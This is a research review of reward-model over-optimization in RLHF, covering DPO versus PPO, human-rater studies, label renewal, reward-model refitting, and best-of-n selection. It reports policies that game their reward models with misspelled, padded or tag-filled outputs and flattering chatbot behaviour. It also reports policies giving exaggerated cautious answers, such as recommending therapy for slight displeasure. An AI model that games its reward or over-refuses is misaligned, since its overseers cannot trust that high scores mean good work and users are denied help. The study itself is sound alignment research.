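### The case for offline training

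Offline DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. PPO usually needs four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network that estimates future reward. DPO needs only the first two, and it doesn't sample responses from the policy during training. In the original DPO experiments (Rafailov et al.), which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO in summarization and single-turn dialogue, and better in controlling sentiment.

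The savings are larger when each response takes a long time to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents for long research tasks with DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. A model attempts each task several times, and the developers pair its two best attempts with its two worst. This produced about 21,000 pairs, which can be reused across training runs without new attempts.

Offline training can also be easier to get right. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, PPO with a small batch size and without their recommended adjustments reduced a model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches and other changes, the success rate reached 44.4%. A team without the time to tune PPO might get better results from DPO, even if well-tuned PPO would beat it. But DPO can be unstable too, and Lanchantin and colleagues' runs often diverged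 suddenly until they adjusted the optimizer's settings.

It is less clear whether offline training has an advantage when labels are scarce. DPO does not need a separate reward model, and a few hundred labels may be too few to train a useful one, but DPO must learn from those same labels. Tang et al., Xu et al. and Lanchantin et al. did not vary the number of labels, so their comparisons do not answer the question. In Google DeepMind's experiments with a simulated judge, offline training needed many more labels than the online method, but the online method also received new labels on its latest responses.

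An offline dataset can contain good responses that the policy would never write itself. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference optimization remains limited by what the policy produces. It can be hard to benefit from such offline responses, though, as Tang and colleagues found when they trained offline policies on a better policy's responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that learning only from the starting policy's responses can require exponentially more data than running DPO on the current policy's responses.

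The most direct conflicting evidence comes from *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages that compared offline and online DPO with the same reward model. The offline policy's score rose by about 0.6 within 200 steps and stayed there, while the online policy's score never moved more than 0.2 from the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this difference to how each method uses the reward model. Online training lets the policy exploit the reward model's biases, according to the paper, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label responses from the starting policy.

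This explanation fits the general theory of frozen reward models, but it cannot be complete, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used a frozen, separately trained reward model and their online policy did much better than their offline one. The results may differ because the reward model in *CroCo* was less reliable for the languages involved, which include Danish. The results of Dong and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of fresh responses depends on the reward model. Researchers could test this by training the same policy online and offline with several reward models and measuring how accurately each reward model ranks the policy's later responses.

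## Measurements with human raters

Measuring over-optimization with human raters costs far more than using a simulated judge. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 labels, while the same number of simulated labels cost $12. At that rate, one human evaluation of a model on 805 instructions cost $242. Plotting a full over-optimization curve requires evaluations at many stages of training, ideally for several training runs, and evaluating ten stages of five runs would cost about $12,000. The most detailed human measurements come from a few projects at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2019 and 2022, which used models much weaker than today's.

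Simulated judges can rank training methods well and still be a poor guide to when to stop optimizing. Dubois and colleagues built a noisy simulation that ranked methods almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.98. Their simulation with GPT-4 as the only judge missed the over-optimization seen with people. It also made picking the best of 1,024 responses look much better than reinforcement learning. When people both gave the training feedback and judged the results, reinforcement learning won 55% of comparisons with a common opponent and best-of-1,024 won 51%.

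Dubois and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's labels were too consistent. A single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels. Inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which a policy can over-optimize sooner.

### Summaries optimized against one reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used human raters to measure how summary quality rose and then fell as optimization continued. The policies summarized Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained a range of policies against a frozen reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using different KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who had posted on Reddit.

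Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with people's actual preferences.

The most heavily optimized policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats, compared with 14 to 18 for the policies behind the paper's main results. Its summaries were long, misspelled and very similar to one another. Many described someone "stubbornly" doing something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". They still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

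According to the paper's list of training data, this reward model learned from about 47,000 labels, of which only about 2,600 involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That policy had moved 1.8 nats from its starting point, and none of the other labelled summaries came from a policy that had moved more than about 3.2 nats. The reward model therefore had to extrapolate when it scored policies that had moved further.

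The researchers later collected about 12,000 labels on policies trained against this reward model and fitted a new reward model to all the labels. The published curve covers only the older model, so it does not show how much further a policy could have trained against the new one.

### A second reward model as a check

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with it and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

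Asking people to compare many stages of training was slow and expensive, so the researchers first tried a cheaper test. They split their labels in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model and used the other only to score its responses. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 of its own responses, after which the training reward model gave higher scores than the held-out one. Larger reward models were more robust.

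The KL penalty did little to constrain the policy. Its weight was 0.001 and the KL divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward.

A gap between the scores of two reward models fitted to halves of the same data is good evidence of over-optimization. Agreement is weak evidence of safety because the two models, like the members of an ensemble, can share a mistake, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The test mainly detects noise that differs between the halves.

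This test could easily have missed a problem that appeared earlier in the same project. Many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy when users expressed slight displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range that the labels covered, while their helpfulness scores could still rise.

Bai and colleagues trace this to the labelling instructions, which had crowdworkers choose the more harmful response. The labels therefore contained plenty of information about what to avoid but little about how to handle a harmful request well. More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

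### Predicted and actual preferences

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare versions of their final policy from different stages of training. The crowdworkers preferred the later versions, but by much less than the reward model's scores had predicted.

An appendix attributes a significant part of this shortfall to differences between the training and test conversations. During training, the policy wrote only the final response in a conversation that other models had produced. In the human test, the two models being compared wrote all the assistant's responses, so the conversations developed differently. Scores from the same reward model also showed a smaller improvement on these conversations.

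By the reward model's own scores, the policy had improved less in live conversations than on stored prompts, so this part of the shortfall was not simply the reward model overrating bad responses. New labels alone might not fix this, because the policy would also need training on conversations like the ones it has with users. The rest of the shortfall appears to reflect errors in the reward model. Bai and colleagues checked whether it came instead from converting scores into predicted win rates, and found that the conversion made little difference.

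### Lower accuracy on better responses

The final reward model from this project predicted people's choices less accurately as the responses improved. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 74% for responses from the original model, 70% for responses chosen by rejection sampling, and 67% for responses from later policies trained by reinforcement learning. (Rejection sampling is another name for best-of-n sampling, and the researchers usually chose from 16 responses.)

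This reward model had trained on labels from all three sources, so these figures aren't good evidence that it had gone out of date. Bai and colleagues conclude that better responses are harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a well-calibrated reward model is right 74% of the time when two scores differ by 1.05 points, and 67% of the time when they differ by 0.71. A smaller difference in quality could therefore produce the whole decline without any policy drift. The reward model also had only 22,000 labels on the later policies' responses, compared with 44,000 and 52,000 helpfulness labels from the other two sources.

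Human raters also find it harder to compare responses from an optimized policy. In the summarization project, labellers agreed with one another on 71% of pairs from a model trained only to imitate human summaries, but on 60% (standard error about 6 points) of pairs from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The reward model's agreement with labellers fell by a similar amount, from 70% to 62%. When a reward model's accuracy falls on new responses, developers should therefore check whether human agreement has fallen as well.

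### Old and new labels in equal numbers

Testing whether fresh labels are better than old ones requires keeping the number of labels the same, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019 with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For one policy, they collected 60,000 labels on the original model's summaries before training. For the other, they collected 60,000 labels during training and refitted the reward model 19 times.

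Three raters then compared the two policies' summaries of 1,024 texts from each of two datasets. The majority preferred the policy with renewed labels for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Renewing the labels made no clear difference when the policies continued stories in a happy or vividly descriptive style. Those tasks needed only about 5,000 labels, and the researchers kept the KL divergence at 6 to 10 nats, so the original labels may have covered the final policy's behaviour well enough.

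The summarization results are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests, because the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs that used human feedback. On Reddit posts, their policy with 60,000 renewed labels won only 40% of its comparisons with the policy that had 30,000. Doubling the labels is unlikely to make a policy that much worse, so chance differences between runs may be almost as large as the apparent benefit of renewal.

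The labellers' standard was also questionable. They preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, although the policy mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. Collecting labels during training made quality control harder, and the researchers did not catch the problem in time. Fresh labels can keep a reward model up to date with labellers' choices, but they can't correct a standard that labellers apply badly.

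Bai and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a much larger model. Crowdworkers had already preferred their policy with renewed labels to an earlier one, but it had about 20% more labels and better training settings. The researchers therefore trained two new 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness, using identical settings and equal amounts of data:

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
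| Labels on the original model's responses | about 44,000 | about 15,000 |
| Labels on rejection-sampled responses | none | about 15,000 |
| Labels on later policies' responses | none | about 15,000 |

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data and the training settings cannot explain this, so the advantage must come from the labels. The result agrees with Wolf and colleagues' equal-sized comparison, which used a simulated judge.

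Both reward models stayed frozen while the policies trained, so the experiment shows that a broader set of labels makes a better frozen reward model. It does not test whether labelling must continue during training. It also can't separate the contributions of the two newer sources. Adding only the labels on rejection-sampled responses, which are all selected from the original model's responses, might have produced much of the gain.

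The labellers may have changed as well. Bai and colleagues say the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the newer labels may have been more careful. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against such changes by including the same type of comparison in most batches. Their labellers' preference between the imitation-trained model and the human-written summaries stayed roughly constant.

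The comparison also does not show how often to renew labels. The later policies came from about five weeks of roughly weekly updates, and the researchers did not try a faster or slower schedule. A third of the labels in the mixture still came from the original model, so the comparison provides no evidence for discarding old labels.

### Human evidence from 2025 and 2026

Few recent comparisons of fixed and renewed feedback use human raters. Zhang compares offline and repeated preference training on conversations that people had labelled, but a reward model judges the resulting policies. The main exception is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, which describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

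Annotators labelled new pairs of responses in batches about a month apart, and after each batch the researchers refitted the reward model to all the labels collected so far. They tested every reward model, old and new, on every batch, so they could separate the effect of outdated labels from the effect of harder comparisons. In "static" labelling, annotators read an existing conversation, while in "interactive" labelling they chatted with the character themselves.

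| Batch in 2024 | Static, previous reward model | Static, refitted | Interactive, previous reward model | Interactive, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The previous month's reward model was barely better than chance on interactive conversations. Adding the new labels raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points without reducing accuracy much on older batches.

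Policy drift may not be the main reason, because it should make a reward model steadily worse as the policy moves further away. The September reward model scored 72.5% on its own static batch, 57.2% on October's, 55.8% on November's and 57.5% on December's, so almost all the loss came between the September and October batches. This pattern could mean that each batch had its own mix of prompts, characters and annotators, and that a reward model learns these along with more general preferences. To separate the explanations, annotators would have to label old and new policies' responses to the same prompts in the same month.

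Meta also measured how much people used each version by randomly assigning them to the new model or the current one for a week. With the twelfth version, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of people using the product hardly changed. Yet a reward model based on users' conversations scored its responses higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A second reward model, based on conversations with internal testers, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time.

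This disagreement resembles the one in Bai and colleagues' split test. It may be a more sensitive warning, because reward models trained on different kinds of conversation probably share fewer errors than two trained on halves of the same dataset. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign of over-optimization, though they base this threshold largely on one failure. The next three versions stayed below it and increased engagement again. Engagement is an imperfect measure of quality, however, since people may keep talking to a chatbot that flatters them.

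Another of Meta's tests supports the idea that a policy needs training on current conversations. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from earlier versions. Engagement per active user was 10.6% higher for the copy trained on the newer prompts. Some of the benefit of renewing feedback data may therefore come from up-to-date prompts, which a developer can collect without new labels.

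## Updating the reward model without new human labels

Refitting a reward model without new labels requires only computing time, so it is much cheaper than collecting new ones. The main objection is that old labels contain no information about behaviour that nobody judged. If the reward model supplies the missing labels itself, it may only become more confident in its mistakes. Refitting can help if it makes better use of the old labels or draws on another source of information, such as what the models learned in pretraining.

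### Reweighting the old labels

A reward model that cannot be right everywhere should at least be right about the responses the policy now writes. Ackermann and colleagues therefore refit it with importance weighting, which gives more weight to labelled pairs that have become likelier under the current policy. The weight of a pair of responses A and B is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

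where the old policy is the one that wrote the labelled responses. Suppose A is five times likelier under the new policy and B is half as likely. The pair's weight is 2.5, so an error on it counts as much as the same error on 2.5 ordinary pairs. With enough pairs, the weighted fit approaches the one that labels on the new policy's responses would produce. The derivation assumes that people would still make the same choice between A and B, so the method cannot correct target drift.

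Reweighting can correct the reward model only where labelled answers exist, as the example of answer length shows. The labels cover answers of 0 to 200 words, and a straight line fitted to them has a slope of +2. If the policy now writes answers of 150 to 200 words, the weights remove shorter answers from the fit and the slope falls to +0.5, the best value for that range. If the policy moves on to 200 to 400 words, the best slope is −2, but there are no labelled answers in that range to reweight. The weights are always defined, because a language model gives every response some probability, but a finite dataset can still contain nothing that resembles the current responses.

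The weights can also become extreme. If a summary has 50 tokens and the new policy makes each one 10% more likely, the whole summary becomes about 117 times as likely. A pair of such summaries has a weight of almost 14,000, and a few pairs like that could dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so a tenfold increase in that weight requires about a hundred times as many labels for the same guarantee. They therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0, which makes all weights equal, and 1, which keeps the full correction.

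### Refitting in stages

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so Ackermann and colleagues train the policy in stages of 100,000 samples. After each stage, they compute the weights for the current policy and refit the reward model to the old labels. They make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate near it. They also reset the optimizer and the value network, since both reflect the old scores, but continue training the same policy. Shorter stages gave worse results, possibly because a new value network is inaccurate at first.

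The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chat answers. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses from each starting policy. The trained policy was evaluated by how often the gold model scored the policy's responses above the reference responses in the dataset.

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
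| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and every other row comes from a single run. On summaries, ordinary training used as many samples as the three stages did, so extra policy training does not explain the gain. Refitting lengthened a Pythia 1B run from 549 to 653 minutes. In a longer single run, the win rate reached 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five, so the benefit of adding stages seemed to be running out.

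On-policy ranking accuracy directly tests whether the reward model stays accurate as the policy changes. Researchers draw pairs of responses from the current policy and count how often the reward model and the judge agree on which is better. Guessing would score 50%. Ackermann and colleagues report this measure only for a toy problem in which an action is a point on a plane. The first reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from the labelled points. Refitting with unflattened weights improved accuracy near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. The reward model had only four hidden units and could not represent the true reward, a situation in which theory predicts that reweighting helps.

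A developer could estimate the same accuracy by having human raters label a sample of pairs. With 400 pairs, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, so the check needs far fewer human labels than a refresh, though it still needs some even if the refit uses none.

### How much the weights contribute

The full method changes several things at once. To separate them, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on summaries once with each of the following set-ups:

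| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with only the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without refitting the reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The other 4.2 points may be partly chance, since each setting was run only once. In a separate test of the flattening power, also with one run per setting, the win rate was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003 and 74.3% at 0.01. There is no obvious reason for the middle value to be the worst, so chance probably changes the win rate by several points from run to run.

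The weights were also almost equal. In all the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. This limits the increase in any pair's weight to 0.23%, and the weight of 2.5 in the earlier example becomes about 1.0009. Weights can fall further than they can rise, but a pair has to become about $e^{100}$ times less likely to lose 10% of its weight. Ratios that large are possible for long responses, so the weights may have had some effect. Ackermann and colleagues compare raising the weights to this power to taking a geometric mean over tokens, but for a pair of 106-token answers, a geometric mean would use a power of 1/212, or about 0.005.

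With nearly equal weights, refitting is close to training a second reward model on the same labels. That alone could help, because the second model may have different random errors, and the policy could no longer benefit from flaws found only in the first. Ensembles of reward models help for a similar reason. Refitting with exactly equal weights would show whether reweighting adds anything, but Ackermann and colleagues did not include that comparison. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for importance weighting.

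### Moving the policy to where scores are reliable

In a follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) kept the reward model frozen and moved only the KL reference, periodically resetting it to the current policy. On the same summarization task, this raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, higher than the 73.6% achieved with refitting. The comparison with refitting is loose because the follow-up used GRPO instead of PPO and trained for a different length of time. Resets also helped Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 0.5B, but not Qwen 1.5B, which scored 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

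Resetting the reference weakens the KL penalty. If the policy reaches the exact optimum in every stage, three stages are equivalent to one stage with a third of the penalty weight. Yet in both papers, ordinary training with a weaker penalty did not match the results of training with a moving reference.

The follow-up's explanation concerns sharp peaks in the score. People should value two nearly identical responses about equally, so if the reward model scores them very differently, some of that difference must be an error, even if nobody knows which score is wrong. Long training between resets seems to move the policy away from such peaks. In a Pythia 1B run, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. As training continued, the frozen reward model became better at predicting the judge's choices between the policy's current responses.

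This partly answers the objection about missing information, because the assumption that quality changes gradually between similar responses requires no new labels and applies to responses that nobody has judged. The researchers also built this assumption directly into training by penalizing the size of the gradient, the vector that determines each policy update. On general instructions, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had a win rate of 59.2% with this penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the training labels and judged the results.

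This method would miss errors that change gradually, and the researchers warn that it may favour flat regions where the reward is wrong. In the length example, the fitted line changes more slowly than the true value at some lengths, so it doesn't look suspicious, and the policy would still write answers that are too long.

### Reading the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token the policy processes. The reward model's input therefore changes along with the policy. The idea came from a comparison of 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses from a public dataset. In the deeper layers of a Llama model, two responses with the same label had more similar hidden states than two with different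 labels.

In the chat experiments, the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt. An added attention layer extracted information from the hidden states, and the reward model combined this information with its own representation of the response, whose weight fell from 100% at the start to 60% or 70% by the end. After each policy update, the reward model trained on one pair per prompt, treating the response it had scored highest as preferred and the one it had scored lowest as rejected. This training changed only the attention layer and the final scoring layer, which kept the extra computation low.

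Huang and colleagues compared several versions, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm RLOO. The chat results are length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, chat | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer trained on its own ranking | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no training | 24.4% | 50.6% |
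| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The second row supports the objection to self-generated labels. Without hidden states, training on the reward model's own ranking helped a little in chat but lowered the win rate on summaries by more than 8 points. Adding hidden states improved the results in both tasks, and replacing them with random noise reduced the chat result to 25.4%.

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on 1,024 labelled pairs from the public dataset, from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy. The reward model had received no new labels, so the policy's hidden states apparently contained information about preferences that the reward model had not been using. This counts against the strict form of the objection. But the test pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the result does not show that the reward model ranked the policy's latest responses more accurately.

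The accompanying theorem does not settle this either. It gives a two-part upper limit on the reward model's error. Useful hidden states reduce the first part but do not affect the second, which grows with policy drift.

R2M could also strengthen existing errors in another way. Late in training, the eight responses to a prompt become similar and receive nearly equal scores, so Huang and colleagues add a term that spreads the scores apart. They answer the concern that this invents differences by arguing that the term has no effect when all the scores are equal, and that random noise cancels out on average when two responses are equally good. That is reasonable for random errors, but a consistent preference for long answers would not cancel out, and training on the highest and lowest scores could reinforce it.

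### Training on the reward model's own ranking

*The Flip Side of RLHF* tested this highest-versus-lowest pairing without hidden states. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 76.0% before training and 76.0% or 76.1% afterwards, depending on the policy. In one example, a prompt asked for the topic of a passage about early colour film, and the policy answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". Both answers are correct, but the reward model scored them 7.47 and 7.72. Training on the second as preferred and the first as rejected teaches the reward model to widen a meaningless gap.

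The paper's own method, SAVE, adds an output to the reward model that predicts the average score the current policy earns on a prompt. Responses that score above this prediction, the anchor, count as good, those below it count as bad, and training moves the two groups' scores apart. The anchor for the film question was 5.38, so both answers counted as good. At the start of training, SAVE ignores responses within about 1.1 points of the anchor, and this margin shrinks to zero by the halfway point. SAVE doesn't use a prompt to train the scores if all its remaining responses fall on the same side of the anchor.

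SAVE raised average benchmark accuracy from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and to 77.3% with a stronger one. Further training on old preference data raised it to 76.4%. With the policy frozen, so that its responses no longer changed, SAVE reached 76.4% and 76.5%, respectively. Letting the policy change therefore added 0.3 points for the first policy and 0.8 for the stronger one. These gains are small, given that changing only the learning rate moved the average between 76.4% and 76.7%.

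The improved reward model was also useful for training a new policy. For the stronger policy model, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 51.7% with the original reward model, 53.3% when SAVE updated the reward model during training, and 54.2% when a new policy was trained with the final updated reward model. R2M reached 52.0% in the same experiment, a much smaller gain than Huang and colleagues found with other models and judges.

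*The Flip Side of RLHF* argues that a policy in training is a good source of data because training pushes it toward responses that expose the reward model's errors. The proof assumes that optimizing the policy makes those errors larger. Even if that is true, the exposed errors can still be labelled incorrectly. Suppose the reward model scores a padded answer 3 points above the anchor when people would put it below. The filter removes only cases where the reward model is uncertain, so this answer passes, is labelled good, and pushes the reward model further in the wrong direction.

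### Self-rewarding models and written criteria

Some methods have no separate reward model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model writes responses, scores them using a prompt, and trains on the resulting preferences with DPO. Over several rounds, it improved at both following instructions and judging responses. The paper presents this as a possible way to take models beyond the human preferences they started with, but predicts that the gains will level off in realistic settings.

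*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler loop, in which a response's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy. Suppose a policy gives two responses probabilities of 60% and 40%. If each round reaches the exact optimum, with a KL penalty of weight 1 and the current policy as the reference, the first response's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This is an improvement if the model usually gives better responses a higher probability. If the first response is the worse one, its probability still rises just as quickly.

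Experiments with repeated self-correction show a similar danger. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), language models used their own feedback to revise translations, texts written under constraints, and mathematical solutions. On the constrained texts, the models' estimates of their progress rose much faster than their measured progress. In mathematics, their bias in favour of their own work grew over ten rounds. GPT-4 and Gemini were somewhat more robust in translation, but their bias still grew. The models' weights did not change, so this is only indirect evidence about training.

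Agreement among a model's responses is not a reliable substitute for labels either. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that samples ten responses to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, the method labels a response from that group as better than one from another group, and refits the reward model to these labels. This did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. With Pythia 1B on summaries, its average win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, and its results varied widely between runs. The most common answer can be wrong, and in open-ended writing a less common answer is often just as good.

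Self-judging is more likely to work when the model's pretraining covered something that the labels did not. For example, a model may correctly judge a claim to be false because of its pretraining, even if no labeller ever saw the claim. Pretraining helps less when quality depends on a particular group's taste or on instructions that the model was never given.

Language-model judges can also follow a written rubric, which a developer can revise during training instead of refitting a reward model. The 2026 experiments by Ackermann and colleagues show why that might be necessary. A small Qwen model, given the correct solutions, scored mathematics answers from 1 to 5. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters that trained on these scores without any penalty fell from 37.5% correct to 1.9%. It produced answers full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored too highly. A new rule against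 such formatting might prevent this. If a person notices the problem and writes the rule, that is new human feedback, though not in the form of labels. Another language model could write the rule instead, but only if it identified the formatting as a problem, which the judge had failed to do.

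## Reports from deployed systems that keep learning

After release, a model may stop changing, or some part of the system may continue to optimize against a reward model, users' reactions or a record of past successes. "Keeps learning" can cover several arrangements, which differ in what changes and in how the new behaviour is evaluated.

| System after release | What changes | What judges new behaviour |
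|---|---|---|
| Model with fixed weights | nothing, until the developer replaces it | nothing |
| Fixed model with best-of-n selection | which response the user sees | a frozen reward model |
| Product retrained on user behaviour | the model's weights | users' reactions, converted into rewards |
| Self-evolving agent | memory, tools, workflow or weights | automatic checks, other models or the agent itself |

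If a developer doesn't change a released model's weights, policy drift ends and only target drift remains. But a product can keep the same name while its weights change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Each update involved new training, so someone who tested GPT-4o twice during that year may have tested two different models.

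### Best-of-n selection with a frozen reward model

A developer can also use a frozen reward model after release, for best-of-n sampling. A larger n gives the reward model more chances to pick a response it overrates. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that with 64 responses to each prompt, the highest-scoring response comes from the top 1% of the policy's responses about half the time. Ordinary accuracy tests average over all responses, so they are a poor measure of the reward model's accuracy within that top 1%.

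*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. They prove that as n, the number of sampled responses, grows, the true reward of best-of-n selection changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows steady improvement, so a developer has to measure which of the four patterns applies.

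The decline can be large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions with checkable answers and used a frozen reward model to choose among up to 512 responses. They also tried penalizing unusual responses. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses and used its prediction error to measure how unusual a new response was. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

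| Benchmark | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

In the last column, the method ignored the reward model's score and chose the most typical response. On two of the three benchmarks, this worked better than any use of the score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also shows that accuracy on GSM8K can peak and then fall while the selected response's score keeps rising. But both papers use reward models from the OASST series, so their agreement is weak evidence about reward models in general.

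Gui and colleagues found fewer failures in a broader test of 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions involved programming problems. In the worst one, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 responses lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points compared with picking one at random. They also tested four reward models on GSM8K and MATH-500 with up to 256 responses and found no clear decline when the reward models saw the question and answer in the usual format. The large losses that Yu and colleagues found may therefore depend on their choice of reward model.

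Sampling n responses per prompt may give good results at one n but not at a larger one. Suppose a reward model's only flaw affects the top 0.1% of responses. About 3% of prompts would produce at least one such response with 32 samples, and 40% would with 512.

Gui and colleagues show that errors without heavy tails also cause a decline if the reward model scores bad responses more erratically than good ones. For example, suppose half the responses are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The scores are right on average, and the errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. This reward model ranks a good response above a bad one 67% of the time. But the highest-scoring of 100 responses usually scores above 4, and in that range bad responses outnumber good ones by 17 to 1.

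The problem also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that choose among candidate actions by predicted safety and task scores. As the number of candidates grew, the robots more often chose actions whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing at random among the high-scoring actions helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

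A developer can undo this kind of over-optimization immediately by lowering n, which is much easier than repairing a policy that has trained on a flawed reward. But finding the right n still requires some responses whose true quality is known, which Khalaf et al. and Gui et al. both use for calibration. If quality depends on human taste, developers must collect new labels. The evidence comes from benchmarks, so it does not show how often commercial products have this problem.

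### Cursor's coding assistant

Cursor first trains its coding assistant, Composer, in simulated environments. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), these give the model the same tools as the released product and closely imitate real problems. A simulation can reproduce the computer fairly well but not the person using it, so the company also trains on real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this process in a 2026 company post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

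In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor uses billions of tokens of customers' interactions with the current version and derives rewards from their reactions. It releases the update only if it does well on a set of evaluations, and says the short cycle helps keep the data close to the current policy.

The post reports results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions. The share of edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These figures come from the company, which does not give error margins, the number of users or the length of the test.

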